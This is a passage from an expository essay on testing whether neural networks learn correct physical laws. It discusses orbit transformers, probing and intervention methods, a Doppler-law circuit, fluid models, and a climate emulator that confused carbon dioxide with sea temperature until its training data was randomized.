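The reason is easy to see from the equation of motion. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r₊ = 2r − r₋ − (Δt)² GM r/|r|³,

where r and r₋ are the present and previous positions as seen from the sun, G is the gravitational constant and M is the sun's mass. The last term is the force on each unit of the planet's mass, times (Δt)². A network that sees only two positions has little choice but to compute something like it. With 100 positions, it can fit an ellipse and follow the curve.

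The longer view also gave better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. An overseer choosing between these networks by forecast error would pick the Keplerian one.

Kepler's laws describe the orbit of a single planet exactly, so an ellipse is correct in that case. The laws fail only when something else, such as another planet, also pulls on the planet. Neither Liu's data nor Vafa's included planets that pull on each other, so nothing in training favoured forces over ellipses. Adding planets heavy enough to change each other's orbits would be a more natural fix than limiting the network's memory, and it would test the force and ellipse models where their predictions differ.

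The two-position method may not work on Vafa's original data either. Liu and colleagues gave every star the same mass. If the mass varies, two positions are enough to work out the planet's velocity but not the strength of its star's pull, so the network would need at least a third position.

### Did the retraining destroy the law?

Retraining changes the network that the overseer wants to examine. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that Vafa's transformer did encode the force and that retraining ruined the encoding. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared two ways of recovering the force from the network. The first freezes the network and trains a linear probe, a weighted sum of its internal activations, to predict the force. The second retrains the whole network, as Vafa and colleagues did.

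| Method | Correlation with the true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the frozen network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Retraining the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Retraining the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The second row is a control. A linear probe recovers much less from the positions alone, so the network must have computed something useful from them.

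The gap between 0.91 and 0.05 doesn't by itself show that retraining destroyed anything, because the 0.05 is the accuracy of the retrained network's own answers, which Vafa and colleagues had already found to be poor. Internò and colleagues have separate evidence for damage. In the deeper layers, the similarity between activations before and after retraining was below 0.2, where 1 means identical. Among the neurons that changed most, the best correlations with the planet's speed and its distance from the star each fell by about 0.15, a small drop for what they call erasure.

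Their retraining also seems to have changed the network's weights in larger steps than Vafa's. They list a learning rate, which controls the step size, of 0.001. This is five times the rate Vafa and colleagues chose for their force vectors and twice the highest that group tried. Every star in the retraining data had the same mass, while the linear probe learned from 10,000 orbits drawn from the network's varied original data. Part of the gap could therefore come from the difference in data rather than from freezing the network.

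A correlation of 0.91 is also not enough to show that the network learned Newton's law. If distances are spread evenly between 1 and 2, a quantity that falls linearly with distance has a correlation of 0.96 with 1/r², so the network might encode distance and nothing else about gravity. Internò and colleagues ran symbolic regression on the linear probe's output and list three formulas. In the simplest, 1/(1/r + 1.16), the force grows with distance. They present another, 0.1/r² plus a leftover sine term, as the recovered law, but its 1/r² term includes neither of the two masses.

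Their best evidence against retraining comes from a different system, a simulated supernova. The networks predicted the explosion badly, and linear probes of the frozen networks recovered little about the explosion's internal energy, with a correlation of about 0.2 and an average error of 140%. Retraining a whole network raised the correlation to 0.71 and cut the error to 18%. An overseer who saw only the retraining result would credit the original network with knowledge it gained during retraining.

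### Absent, unused or overwritten

A failed retraining test could mean that the network never encoded the law, that it encodes the law but doesn't use it for the new task, or that retraining overwrote it.

There is a good theoretical reason why the law might be absent. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that a transformer can look back at any earlier item in its input, so training it to predict the next item does not push it to summarize the past in a compact state, such as a position, a velocity and a mass. Liu's Keplerian network shows what a transformer may do instead. But "absent" is probably too strong for the force on a planet, which could be read even from that network with an R² of about 0.9.

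A network can also encode a quantity without using it. *The Objective Decides* (2026) notes that neither Vafa's test nor similar work on what networks encode shows whether a quantity that can be read from a network causally affects its predictions. Establishing that requires intervening on the network's internals.

Whether retraining draws on what a network has already learned can depend on the task. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained a transformer on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities without giving it their coordinates, and a recognizable world map formed in its activations. He then added 100 invented cities in the Atlantic. Retraining on questions about angles let the network use the new cities in all the other kinds of question, but retraining on distances let it use them only for distances. Both runs started from the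 same network with the same map, so a tester who had chosen only distances might have concluded that there was no map.

If retraining overwrote what the model had learned, its scores should get worse as retraining goes on. Vafa and colleagues checked this for Othello, and the transformer's scores changed little. It scored 0.78 for respecting state and 0.59 for distinguishing it after 10 steps of retraining, and 0.71 and 0.63 after 500. Overwriting is therefore unlikely to explain the low Othello scores. The number of labelled examples mattered far more. Going from 10 examples to 500 raised the score for distinguishing state from 0.36 to 0.85 but lowered the score for respecting it from 0.86 to 0.58. A network that worked from the board state should have improved on both.

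Nobody seems to have published the same check for orbits, although it would take little effort. The orbit transformer most plausibly encodes distance and speed fairly well, but has no clean representation of the force and can't build one from a few labels. Retraining may have made this worse, but Internò's results don't show that it was the main cause.

How much a failure matters depends on what the overseer wants the model for. Someone who plans to adapt it to new tasks can rely on the result, because the retrained network is the one they will use. The result is less informative about the forecasts the network already makes. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) gave similar orbit transformers extra training on physical quantities, then tested them both by retraining on 25 force labels per orbit and by letting them forecast freely. Extra training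 on angular momentum improved the forecasts, but a better reading of a physical quantity did not guarantee better long forecasts.

A passing result needs checking too, as the supernova case shows. The simplest control is to train a network with random initial weights on the same small datasets, as Vafa and colleagues did for Othello. If that network does as well as the pretrained model, the test has measured what a network can learn from those datasets rather than what the model had already learned.

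## Looking inside the network for the law

An overseer who has the weights can study a network's activations instead of retraining it. Activations are the numbers that the network's units pass to one another as it computes a prediction.

### Reading, listing and changing activations

If a probe, usually a weighted sum of a layer's activations, can predict a quantity on new inputs, the layer holds enough information to work out that quantity. But a probe can also score highly by reading a related quantity. Suppose a pendulum simulator represents only the angle θ, and someone probes it for sin θ. If the test angles are spread evenly from −90° to 90°, the probe reaches an R² of 0.986 just by rescaling θ. A simulator that had learned only the small-angle approximation would therefore get a score that looks like good evidence for the exact law.

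Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder without first choosing a quantity to look for. It is a second network that approximates the original network's activations as a sum f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed pattern, called a feature, and each f is that feature's strength. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero. This produces a long list of candidate features, but someone still has to work out what each one stands for, and the list doesn't show whether the original network's output depends on any of them.

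Researchers test that dependence with an intervention. They change some activations during a run, leave the rest alone, and see whether the output changes.

### Readable but unused

In the earlier table, C is always twice S. Suppose a network copies S and C into two internal units and then computes y = 3S from the first. A probe can read C perfectly from the second unit, but the network doesn't use that unit to compute y, so changing its value leaves y the same.

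Interventions can mislead here as well. To change a quantity, researchers usually move the activations along the direction that the probe reads. C always equals 2S in this table, so a probe trained on it can't distinguish the two, and an ordinary fit spreads its weights over both units (0.4 times the first plus 0.8 times the second). Suppose a researcher starts from a row with S = 1 and C = 2 and moves the activations along that direction until the probe reads 10, the value of C when S is 5. Both units change, to 5 and 10, and y jumps from 3 to 15. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the network uses C. Training the probe on rows where C isn't twice S would avoid the mistake, if such rows exist.

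### Energy in a pendulum network

*The Objective Decides* combines a probe with an intervention to find out when a network uses a conserved quantity. Its main example is a small network that receives a pendulum's angle and speed and predicts what both will be a moment later. A probe reads the pendulum's energy from the hidden layer with an R² of 1.00.

The intervention uses pairs of states, a target and a donor. The researcher runs the network on the target, replaces the part of the activations along the energy direction with the donor's, and lets the network finish its one-step prediction. τ is the correlation, over many pairs, between the change in the prediction and the difference in energy. It would be near 1 if the network relied on energy in a simple way, but it was −0.01.

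A new output stage was then trained on the same frozen activations to predict how far the pendulum swings, which depends only on its energy. With this output stage, the same test gave a τ of 0.97. Other systems showed a similar pattern, including Poseidon-B, a pretrained fluid model with 158 million parameters.

| System | Quantity | Probe R² | τ, network's own prediction | τ, new output stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
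| Pendulum | Energy | 1.00 | −0.01 | 0.97 |
| Particle under a central force | Angular momentum | 0.99 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| Two-body orbit | Energy | 0.80 | −0.02 | 0.39 |
| Poseidon-B | Kinetic energy | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

The paper concludes that the training objective determines whether a network uses a quantity. The last column supports this less than it appears to, because the original network never changed, and an output stage trained to produce a quantity equivalent to energy has to use energy in some form. The column is more useful as a check that the method can detect use when it occurs.

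The near-zero values could also be misleading, because opposite effects cancel in a correlation. Suppose a network did use energy, and a higher value made the pendulum move faster in whichever direction it was already going. The predicted velocity would rise for half the states and fall for the other half, so τ would still be about zero. The paper compares the effect with that of a random direction, but it seems to use slopes, which cancel in the same way. The average absolute change would be a better measure.

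The reporting also contains some errors. The main table gives a probe R² of 0.99 for energy in a wave system, while the text gives 0.13 for the network that predicts the wave's next state. One τ is listed as −1.02, but a correlation cannot be below −1.

The pendulum network may have learned the right law even if it doesn't use energy. The equation of motion contains sin θ but no energy term, so a perfect simulator could work without computing energy. To tell the exact law from the small-angle one, an overseer would do better to look for the restoring force, which differs between the two.

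The most important result for an overseer comes from twelve networks trained on a task they could also solve by a shortcut. Probes recovered the intended quantity from all twelve with an R² of 1.00, but outside the training conditions, six networks kept an accuracy of 1.00 and the other six fell to 0.14. The difference between the two kinds of τ separated the groups. It was about 0.66 for the networks that stayed accurate and −0.13 for those that failed. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.97, although that figure mostly reflects the split between two very distinct groups.

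Networks do use some of the quantities that probes can read. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) tested three video generators on a rolling ball. Pushing the activations towards "right" turned around balls that would have rolled left, and did so more often than a written prompt asking for rightward motion. Pushing the activations towards "left" turned none of the balls to the right.

### A circuit for the Doppler law

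Chen, Parker and Arora (2026), in *LAWFUL*, set a higher standard. They want to identify the components that carry out a law, confirm that these follow it over its whole range, and check that they rule out what it forbids.

Their example is a network with 3.2 million parameters that takes the positions of 53 markers on a walking person and predicts what a radar would record. The law is the Doppler formula f = 2v/λ, where v is the speed along the line to the radar, λ is the radar's wavelength and f is the shift in frequency. Neither v nor f appears in the training data. The method has six steps:

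1. Compute v for each marker from its positions, and reduce the predicted radar signal to its average frequency, weighted by power.
2. Alter the recording so that every v is multiplied by a number α while sideways motion stays the same. By the law, the average frequency should also be multiplied by α.
3. Score how closely the network follows this over many values of α, where 1 is perfect.
4. Run the original recording, but insert activations from the altered one into a few chosen components. If the output responds as it would to the whole altered recording, those components are sufficient. Then insert the altered activations everywhere else instead, and check that the response disappears.
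5. Repeat the comparison over the range in which the law should hold.
6. Change something that the law says has no effect.

The network scored 0.988. Nine of its 18 components were enough to keep 91% of that score, and three kept about half. A probe could not read v well from any single attention head among the nine (the best R² was 0.21), but it reached 0.76 using the heads together. Most of the response came from which moments in the recording the heads attended to. Chen and colleagues suggest that the network compares positions at two moments and adjusts the gap between them to suit the speed.

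The score can't detect a wrong constant. It compares each altered output with the network's own unaltered output, so a network that had learned f = 3v/λ would get a perfect 1. The network's ordinary prediction error would reveal the mistake.

The range of α was also modest, from −1.16 to 1.16, because the radar can resolve speeds only up to 2.6 metres per second and the fastest body speed in the training data was 2.24. The network and the nine-component circuit both followed the law within that range but departed from it outside, and the circuit did so sooner when the motion was reversed. Chen and colleagues suspect that other components handle the reversal, but didn't identify them.

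For the last step, Chen and colleagues used the fact that sideways motion causes almost no Doppler shift. They removed all motion towards or away from the radar and scaled the remaining sideways motion, and the output barely responded. But the components outside the circuit barely responded either, so this doesn't show that the circuit enforces the rule. They describe this part of their work as groundwork.

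### Twenty thousand features in a fluid model

Walrus is a large transformer trained on many kinds of physical simulation, from sliding fluids to supernovae. In *Sparse Probes, Murky Physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald applied a sparse autoencoder to one of Walrus's layers and got more than 20,000 features. They used enstrophy, a measure of how much a fluid is swirling, to choose which features to examine. They focused on shear flow, where layers of fluid slide past one another.

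Some groups of features played similar roles across different flow settings, but the pattern was intermittent and didn't match the standard ways physicists break down a flow. Walrus also made some structures too diffuse and others too concentrated, and Rosenfeld and Sonnewald linked part of this to changes in which features were active. They did not find a recognizable law. Walrus may not have learned one, or the method may have missed it, since they examined only one layer and an autoencoder can introduce artifacts.

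Fear, McCabe and colleagues (2025) had more success with the same model in *Physics Steering*. They averaged its activations over flows with vortices and subtracted the average over smooth flows. Adding this difference to the activations during new simulations produced vortices in smooth flows, and subtracting it removed existing ones. The same difference also produced spirals in a simulated chemical reaction that involved no fluid flow.

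This shows that Walrus has an internal direction that controls swirling, but not that it has the right rule for how a vortex grows or decays. Fear and colleagues leave open whether the altered flows are physically possible. In one test, subtracting the vortex direction turned the pressure pattern upside down, although removing a vortex should have flattened it. Forcing a vortex into a flow that was far from forming one badly distorted the pressure and velocity.

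### A network trained on the equation itself

A physics-informed network is trained with a penalty for breaking a known equation. In *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs*, Patkhedkar, Lakhani and colleagues (2026) looked for the equation's terms inside such a network. Their tool increases the weights of one layer at a time by a random amount, usually less than 10%, and assigns each physical quantity to the layer that affects it most. They did this 100 times on a single network with 3,021 parameters.

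The network had learned one solution of the Burgers equation, u_t + u u_x = ν u_xx, where u is the fluid's velocity and ν its viscosity. The tool assigned viscosity to the same layer in 69 of the 100 trials, but strengthening that layer usually changed the flow in the opposite direction to the one expected. The other assignments were unstable. When Patkhedkar and colleagues looked only at a later part of the training period, two of the seven quantities were assigned to the same layer as before, although the network's error was still only 5.4%. Beyond the training period, only one quantity was assigned to the same layer, and the error was 32%.

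It isn't surprising that they failed to find a proper viscosity component. This network takes a position and a time and returns the velocity for one flow with a fixed viscosity, ν. It stores a solution of the equation, which doesn't require representing ν separately. The instability is also hard to interpret, because many of the original assignments were weak. For example, the top layer for velocity won only 35 of the 100 trials, so a small change could put another layer ahead.

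### Two algorithms or one?

Researchers may disagree about which rule a network follows, even when it is tiny and they can inspect all of it. The best-known case is modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 10 plus 3 is 1. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (*The Clock and the Pizza*, 2023) trained networks to add numbers on a "clock" with 59 hours and concluded that different networks reached the same answers by different algorithms.

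Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle, with a at the angle wa and b at wb. The Clock algorithm adds the two angles. The Pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The line from the centre through this midpoint identifies the sum. The midpoint's distance from the centre depends on a − b and is close to zero when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other. A Pizza network should therefore be less confident about such pairs, while a Clock network should treat all pairs alike. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from one network, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the outputs and the Clock formula explained 75%.

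Later work disputes the conclusion. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are two implementations of a single, more abstract algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, argue that the Clock algorithm doesn't arise in practice. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, trained hundreds more, and found nearly the same geometry in both types.

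Part of this dispute is about how much two computations can differ and still count as the same algorithm. The answer hardly matters for addition, because there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers and anyone can check them all. A physical simulator has too many possible inputs to check, and two algorithms that agree on the tested inputs may disagree on others.

### What the weights add

Much of the evidence in *LAWFUL* doesn't require access to the weights. Anyone who can run the network on altered recordings could measure the 0.988, find where the network stops following the law, and test sideways motion. The weights were needed only to find which components were responsible. Knowing the components helps with repairing a network or explaining a failure, but it adds little evidence that the network follows the law.

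The twelve networks with a shortcut provide a better argument for access. With the weights frozen, the intervention separated the good networks from the bad ones, which probes could not do. That would be especially valuable for a network trained on observations of nature, where an overseer often can't get data from new conditions. So far, the evidence comes from only one artificial task.

**Larger networks.** Large networks tend to store a quantity in many places at once, so changing one copy has little effect. This is a bigger obstacle than computing time, since the test on Poseidon-B needed only one forward step per pair. *The Objective Decides* measured this redundancy in pendulum networks of different widths, which had to use the energy because their output stage reported it.

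| Units in the hidden layer | Probe R² | τ when one direction is changed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.36 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.61 |
| 16 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 32 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
| 64 | 0.98 | 0.19 |

With 64 units, the test almost missed a quantity that the network was certainly using. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (2026) had a similar problem steering the direction of motion in a video model. Changing one to five directions in the activations left an average error of more than 50°, while changing about 20 cut it to 12°. In a large network, finding no effect from changing a single direction is therefore only weak evidence that the network doesn't use the quantity. For the original pendulum network, *The Objective Decides* also changed 5 and 16 directions and found no effect.

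**Laws that nobody has proposed.** Nearly all these methods require the researcher to name a quantity or law first. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method takes the law as given. Rosenfeld and Sonnewald needed enstrophy to choose among their 20,000 features, even though they used a sparse autoencoder, which seems to avoid this requirement.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy by estimating how a network would respond if its training data contained slightly more of some physical quantity. In a simulator of colliding grains, the attention heads' response to total collision force changed sign just as the network began to predict collisions well. The user still has to choose the quantity, but trying many takes little more work than trying one. The method shows when a network learns to handle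 collisions, but it doesn't test whether the network has learned the right law for them.

The objection is most serious when scientists hope to discover a new law from a network. An overseer usually knows the intended law, and for an emulator can look it up in the parent model's code. But the overseer lacks a list of lookalikes, and probing only for the intended law can be falsely reassuring. Liu and colleagues recognized their orbit network as Keplerian because they probed for the ellipse as well as the force.

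## A climate emulator that confused carbon dioxide with sea temperature

Carbon dioxide and sea surface temperature have risen together for decades, so a network trained on data from those decades can attribute the effects of one to the other. This happened in versions of the Ai2 Climate Emulator (ACE) trained on output from SHiELD, a physics-based atmosphere model from a US government laboratory. The developers found the fault, traced it to the training data, repaired most of it and checked the repair against new SHiELD runs.

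### What the sea and carbon dioxide each do

When the sea surface warms, the lower atmosphere warms too, and the land warms more than the sea. Zhang and Merlis (2025), in *The Equilibrium Response of Atmospheric Machine-Learning Models to Uniform Sea Surface Temperature*, point to the usual explanation. The air a few kilometres up has nearly the same temperature over land and sea. Air rising from a warmer sea carries more moisture, which releases heat as it condenses, so the air aloft warms more than the sea surface does. Air rising from dry land gets less of this extra heat, so the ground has to warm more to keep up with the air above it.

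Carbon dioxide has its strongest direct effect in the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 to 15 kilometres up. Extra carbon dioxide there radiates more heat away, and the air cools within weeks. Carbon dioxide warms the air near the ground mainly by warming the oceans, which takes years to decades. If someone raises the concentration but holds the sea temperature fixed, the air near the ground changes little.

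| Change | Air near the ground | Stratosphere |
|---|---|---|
| Warmer seas, same carbon dioxide | Warms, most over land | Changes little |
| More carbon dioxide, same seas | Changes little | Cools |
| Both together | Warms | Cools |

A network that has seen only the last row can't tell which input causes which effect.

### Missing warming, cold land and a sudden jump

ACE2-SHiELD, a network with 450 million parameters, predicts the atmosphere six hours ahead. It learned from SHiELD simulations of the years since 1940, which used observed sea temperatures and carbon dioxide concentrations, and it closely reproduced the warming over that period. Watt-Meyer, Henn and colleagues, in *ACE2*, then let the seas warm as observed but held carbon dioxide at its 1940 level. The cooling of the stratosphere disappeared, as it should have, but so did much of the warming near the ground, which should have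 remained.

They had no SHiELD run of the same experiment, so they could compare the result only with what they expected from physics. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, later ran SHiELD with carbon dioxide held at its 1979 level. Between 1980 and 2020, ACE2-SHiELD warmed by only about 0.3 K (0.3 °C), less than SHiELD did with the same sea surface temperatures.

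A harsher test warms the sea by 4 K everywhere and keeps carbon dioxide at its historical values. The land should warm more than the sea, but in ACE2-SHiELD the land cooled, and the air over the sea warmed only slightly. The fault also appears in a version of ACE trained on ERA5 instead of SHiELD's data. When Zhang and Merlis warmed the seas by 2 K in that version, some land areas warmed and others cooled. Global rainfall still increased by about the right amount, so checking it alone would have missed the fault.

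The sudden jump came from a sister model, ACE2-SOM. Clark, Watt-Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *ACE2-SOM*, connected ACE to a slab ocean, which treats the upper ocean as a single well-mixed layer of water. The layer's temperature T obeys

ρch dT/dt = F + Q,

where ρ, c and h are the water's density, specific heat and depth, F is the heat coming in from the air, and Q is a fixed allowance for ocean currents. The sea can therefore warm in response to carbon dioxide instead of following a script. The training data came from three settled climates, with carbon dioxide at one, two and four times its 1997 level of 363 parts per million. ACE2-SOM did very well on a settled climate at three times that level, which it had never seen. Its error in average surface temperature was 74% smaller than that of a coarser version of SHiELD.

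Clark and colleagues then quadrupled carbon dioxide in a single step. In SHiELD, the lower atmosphere warms over several years as the slab ocean warms. In ACE2-SOM, the lower atmosphere reached its final state in about 90 days, and the stratosphere did so in less than 15 days. The air gained heat and moisture much faster than the energy flowing into it allowed.

The slab ocean did warm at about the right rate, but only because several errors mostly cancelled. One error was that the sea surface emitted 5 to 10 watts per square metre too much infrared radiation. A surface at temperature T emits σT⁴, where σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant, so each extra kelvin adds 4σT³, or about 5.8 watts per square metre at 294 K. To emit that much, the sea would have had to be 0.9 to 1.7 K too warm, and its temperature error was never that large.

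Clark and colleagues also ran a test that changed only carbon dioxide. With the same air and sea, extra carbon dioxide should noticeably affect only two radiation flows, reducing the infrared that escapes to space and increasing the infrared that reaches the ground. ACE2-SOM got both roughly right, but it also changed the sunlight at the surface and the infrared that the surface emits, neither of which should depend on carbon dioxide. It correctly kept the sunlight reflected to space about the same, but copies trained from other seeds did not, so this result seems to have been luck.

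### Carbon dioxide as a label

The two emulators learned from different data, but in both datasets carbon dioxide and sea temperature were correlated, which made their effects hard to separate. The correlation was even stronger in the settled climates than in the historical runs, because each carbon dioxide concentration came with its own range of sea temperatures.

The six-hour step probably made the problem worse, because carbon dioxide's real effect on the air over six hours is tiny compared with ordinary weather. The concentration is much more useful as a label for which climate a map of the atmosphere comes from. Clark and colleagues suggested in 2024 that after a sudden change in carbon dioxide, ACE2-SOM was mainly predicting the typical climate for the given concentration rather than the next six hours. This lookalike rule works only when the air has had time to adjust to its carbon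 dioxide.

A milder test, in which carbon dioxide rose by 2% a year for 70 years, showed signs of the same rule in the stratosphere. SHiELD's stratosphere cooled steadily, while ACE2-SOM's cooled too slowly, with an abrupt temperature drop in simulated year 2049 and a slight warming in 2072. Humidity jumped at about the same times. Clark and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to associate ranges of carbon dioxide concentration with the stratospheric conditions of its three training climates.

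Confounded inputs can also produce the stranger result, in which land cools when the sea warms. In the earlier two-input table, where C is always twice S and y is 3S, the formula y = 2C − S fits every row, but y falls if S rises while C stays fixed. When inputs rise together, too much weight on one can hide a weight of the wrong sign on the other. Nobody has shown that ACE2-SHiELD contains anything so simple, but its training data did not rule it out.

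More data of the same kind didn't help. Clark and colleagues trained four more copies on the run with gradually rising carbon dioxide, which covers many more concentrations than the three settled climates. These copies failed the quadrupling and radiation tests in much the same way, because the seas in that run warmed along with the carbon dioxide.

### Random carbon dioxide

Watt-Meyer and colleagues had already suggested making extra SHiELD runs with one input fixed and the other rising. Clark and colleagues instead chose the carbon dioxide at random. They ran SHiELD nine times for five years each, after a three-month warm-up. The seas followed the same script in every run, an ordinary seasonal cycle plus a uniform warming of 1 K a year. Every 30 days, each run received a new carbon dioxide concentration,

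X(t) = 2ⁿ⁽ᵗ⁾ X₀,

with the exponent n(t) drawn evenly from the range −2 to 2. X₀ was the 1997 level in three of the runs, twice that in three and four times that in the other three. In a run centred on 363 parts per million, for example, a draw of n = 1.5 gives about 1,030, and the next month's draw could bring the figure down to 100. Over all nine runs, the concentration could be anything from 91 to about 5,800.

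Drawing the exponent rather than the concentration spreads the warming effect evenly, because each doubling traps roughly the same amount of extra heat. The 30-day interval gives the stratosphere time to nearly reach balance before the next change. Each draw also shows the network what happens just after a sudden jump in concentration, which the earlier training data never contained.

These runs needed little computing time. At the speed the group reported in 2024, about 11 simulated years a day, SHiELD would finish all nine in around four days, or in half a day if they ran in parallel.

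The new emulator, ACE2S-SHiELD+, was trained on 90 simulated years: 30 from historical runs, 30 from settled climates and 30 from six of the random runs. ACE2-SHiELD used about 132 years and ACE2-SOM used 120. Two thirds of the new emulator's data still had the old confounding, but a rule that used carbon dioxide as a label could not fit the other third.

### Better data or a better network?

ACE2S-SHiELD+ also has a newer design than its predecessors. It is larger and adds randomness to its predictions to keep fine detail from blurring, so beating ACE2-SHiELD would not show that the random runs had helped. To separate the possible causes, Clark and colleagues trained the new network with and without the random runs, and with and without a constraint that conserves energy, using two seeds for each of the four versions. The versions without random runs had 45 historical years and 45 settled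 years instead, so all four trained on the same amount of data.

The constraint acts at the end of every six-hour step. The software adds up the heat that the network predicts will enter and leave the atmosphere through its top and bottom, and compares the total with the change in the atmosphere's energy. If they don't match, it shifts the temperature everywhere by the same amount to make them match. It also adds a constant 1.13 watts per square metre, to match the heat that SHiELD gains without a physical source.

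| Random runs in training | Energy constraint | Seas 4 K warmer | Carbon dioxide quadrupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Still wrong | Much too fast |
| No | Yes | Still wrong | Too fast |
| Yes | No | Accurate | Accurate |
| Yes | Yes (ACE2S-SHiELD+) | Accurate | Accurate |

With the seas 4 K warmer, ACE2S-SHiELD+ predicted the change in air temperature near the ground with a typical error of 0.22 K across the globe. The newer design and mixed data had improved the predictions somewhat on their own, but the random runs were crucial. The energy constraint made no clear difference in this test.

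The constraint couldn't repair the response because it checks the network's temperatures against the network's own predictions of heat flow, and a wrong rule can keep those two consistent, just as a wrong law of gravity can conserve energy. The constraint did help after a quadrupling of carbon dioxide, where ACE2-SOM's most obvious error had been to create energy. Without the random runs, though, it only slowed the jump, and the network had still not reached the right final climate after ten years. When the random runs were included, the network nearly conserved energy even without the constraint.

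In 36 simulations of the first 90 days after a quadrupling of carbon dioxide, ACE2S-SHiELD+ closely matched SHiELD's rainfall, radiation, and temperature at every height. It also reproduced a drop in reflected sunlight over the oceans. In SHiELD, that drop comes mainly from a loss of clouds, which ACE has no variable for.

A mild test would have missed much of this. When Clark and colleagues held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level, the version with the constraint but no random runs did fairly well near the ground, and its main error was a stratosphere that was too cold. Its errors became serious only when the two inputs were badly mismatched.

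The tests ACE2S-SHiELD+ passed used new scenarios, but these were well inside the range of its training data. The random runs included seas up to 5 K warmer at ordinary carbon dioxide levels, and quadrupled carbon dioxide over seas that had hardly warmed. Passing the tests is good evidence that the network learned the separate effects of the two inputs within that range, but it doesn't establish how the network behaves with seas 8 K warmer.

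ACE2S-SHiELD+ was also about as good as its two predecessors at the tasks they had done well, so learning to separate the inputs seems not to have hurt its performance much.

### A sudden warming in year 506

Clark and colleagues ran the new emulator for 1,000 years in each of four settled climates. Three runs were stable. In year 506 of the fourth, the northward wind in the stratosphere fluctuated, and within a year almost all the stratosphere's water vapour had gone. The air near the ground then warmed by 1.6 K over about eight years, although carbon dioxide had not changed. ACE2-SOM had completed all four of its 1,000-year runs without trouble.

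The cause is unknown, though tests of the other versions suggest that neither the random runs nor the energy constraint was mainly responsible. The constraint was active throughout but did not prevent a false warming about as large as all human-caused warming so far, so someone monitoring only the energy budget would have seen no problem.

The emulator's other faults are smaller. Its temperatures are less accurate around sea ice, possibly because the ice varied little in the training data. It produces very light rain too often, and its stratosphere still makes some unphysical jumps when carbon dioxide rises gradually, though they are milder than ACE2-SOM's. Sea ice follows a fixed yearly cycle in the slab-ocean runs, so it can't melt back as the planet warms.

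Carbon dioxide is also the only greenhouse gas the emulator takes as input. Methane and aerosols (fine particles in the air) changed over the same decades, and a projection for a realistic future would need their separate effects too. Aerosols will be harder to randomize because their effect depends on their location as well as their amount.

### Nobody can randomize the real atmosphere

All of these results measure how well ACE copies SHiELD. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that the remedy works only for an emulator of a physics-based model, since no one can set the real planet's carbon dioxide to a new level every month. The version of ACE trained on ERA5 has the same confounded inputs and no equivalent remedy.

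A network could train on both ERA5 and random runs from a physics-based model, but its response to carbon dioxide would then come largely from that model. This matters most for clouds. Zhang and Merlis note that physics-based models disagree substantially about how clouds change the reflection of sunlight as the planet warms. ACE2S-SHiELD+ may have learned SHiELD's cloud response to warming almost perfectly, but that response may be wrong.

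### Leaving carbon dioxide to a physics scheme

Another way to avoid the confusion is to calculate carbon dioxide's heating effect separately, so the network doesn't have to learn it. In *Examining Fast Radiatively Driven Responses Using Machine-Learning Weather Emulators*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2026) used a version of ACE with no carbon dioxide input, trained on the atmosphere model of E3SM with carbon dioxide fixed at its 2010 level. At every six-hour step, a conventional radiation program calculates how fast each layer of air would heat up at the 2010 concentration and at a new one. The software adds the difference to the temperatures, and ACE continues from the adjusted values.

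Quadrupling carbon dioxide adds only about 0.1 K a day of heating to the lower atmosphere, but its effect on rainfall is clearly predictable from physics. The lower atmosphere steadily loses heat by radiation, and the heat released when water vapour condenses into rain replaces most of it. With more carbon dioxide, the air loses less heat, so if sea temperatures stay the same, rainfall should decrease slightly within days.

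In the standard ACE, rainfall rose instead, while evaporation fell, so the extra rain had no source. Mahesh and colleagues suspect another lookalike. Because the tropics are warmer and rainier than the rest of the world, the network may have learned to associate warm air with rain. It combines information from the whole globe to predict rain at each point, which could make it easier to confuse uniform warming with a temperature difference between regions.

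The team repaired this without changing the training data. The new design predicts rain at each point only from the air above that point and its immediate neighbours, roughly as physics-based models do, and adds a local component to the rest of the forecast. The redesigned emulator reproduced the parent model's global changes in rain and evaporation, in sign and size, at carbon dioxide concentrations from half to eight times the 2010 level. Success at four times that level is weaker evidence because the team used the response there to choose among designs, but they did not use the other levels to choose. Forcing the standard design to conserve moisture did not produce the right response.

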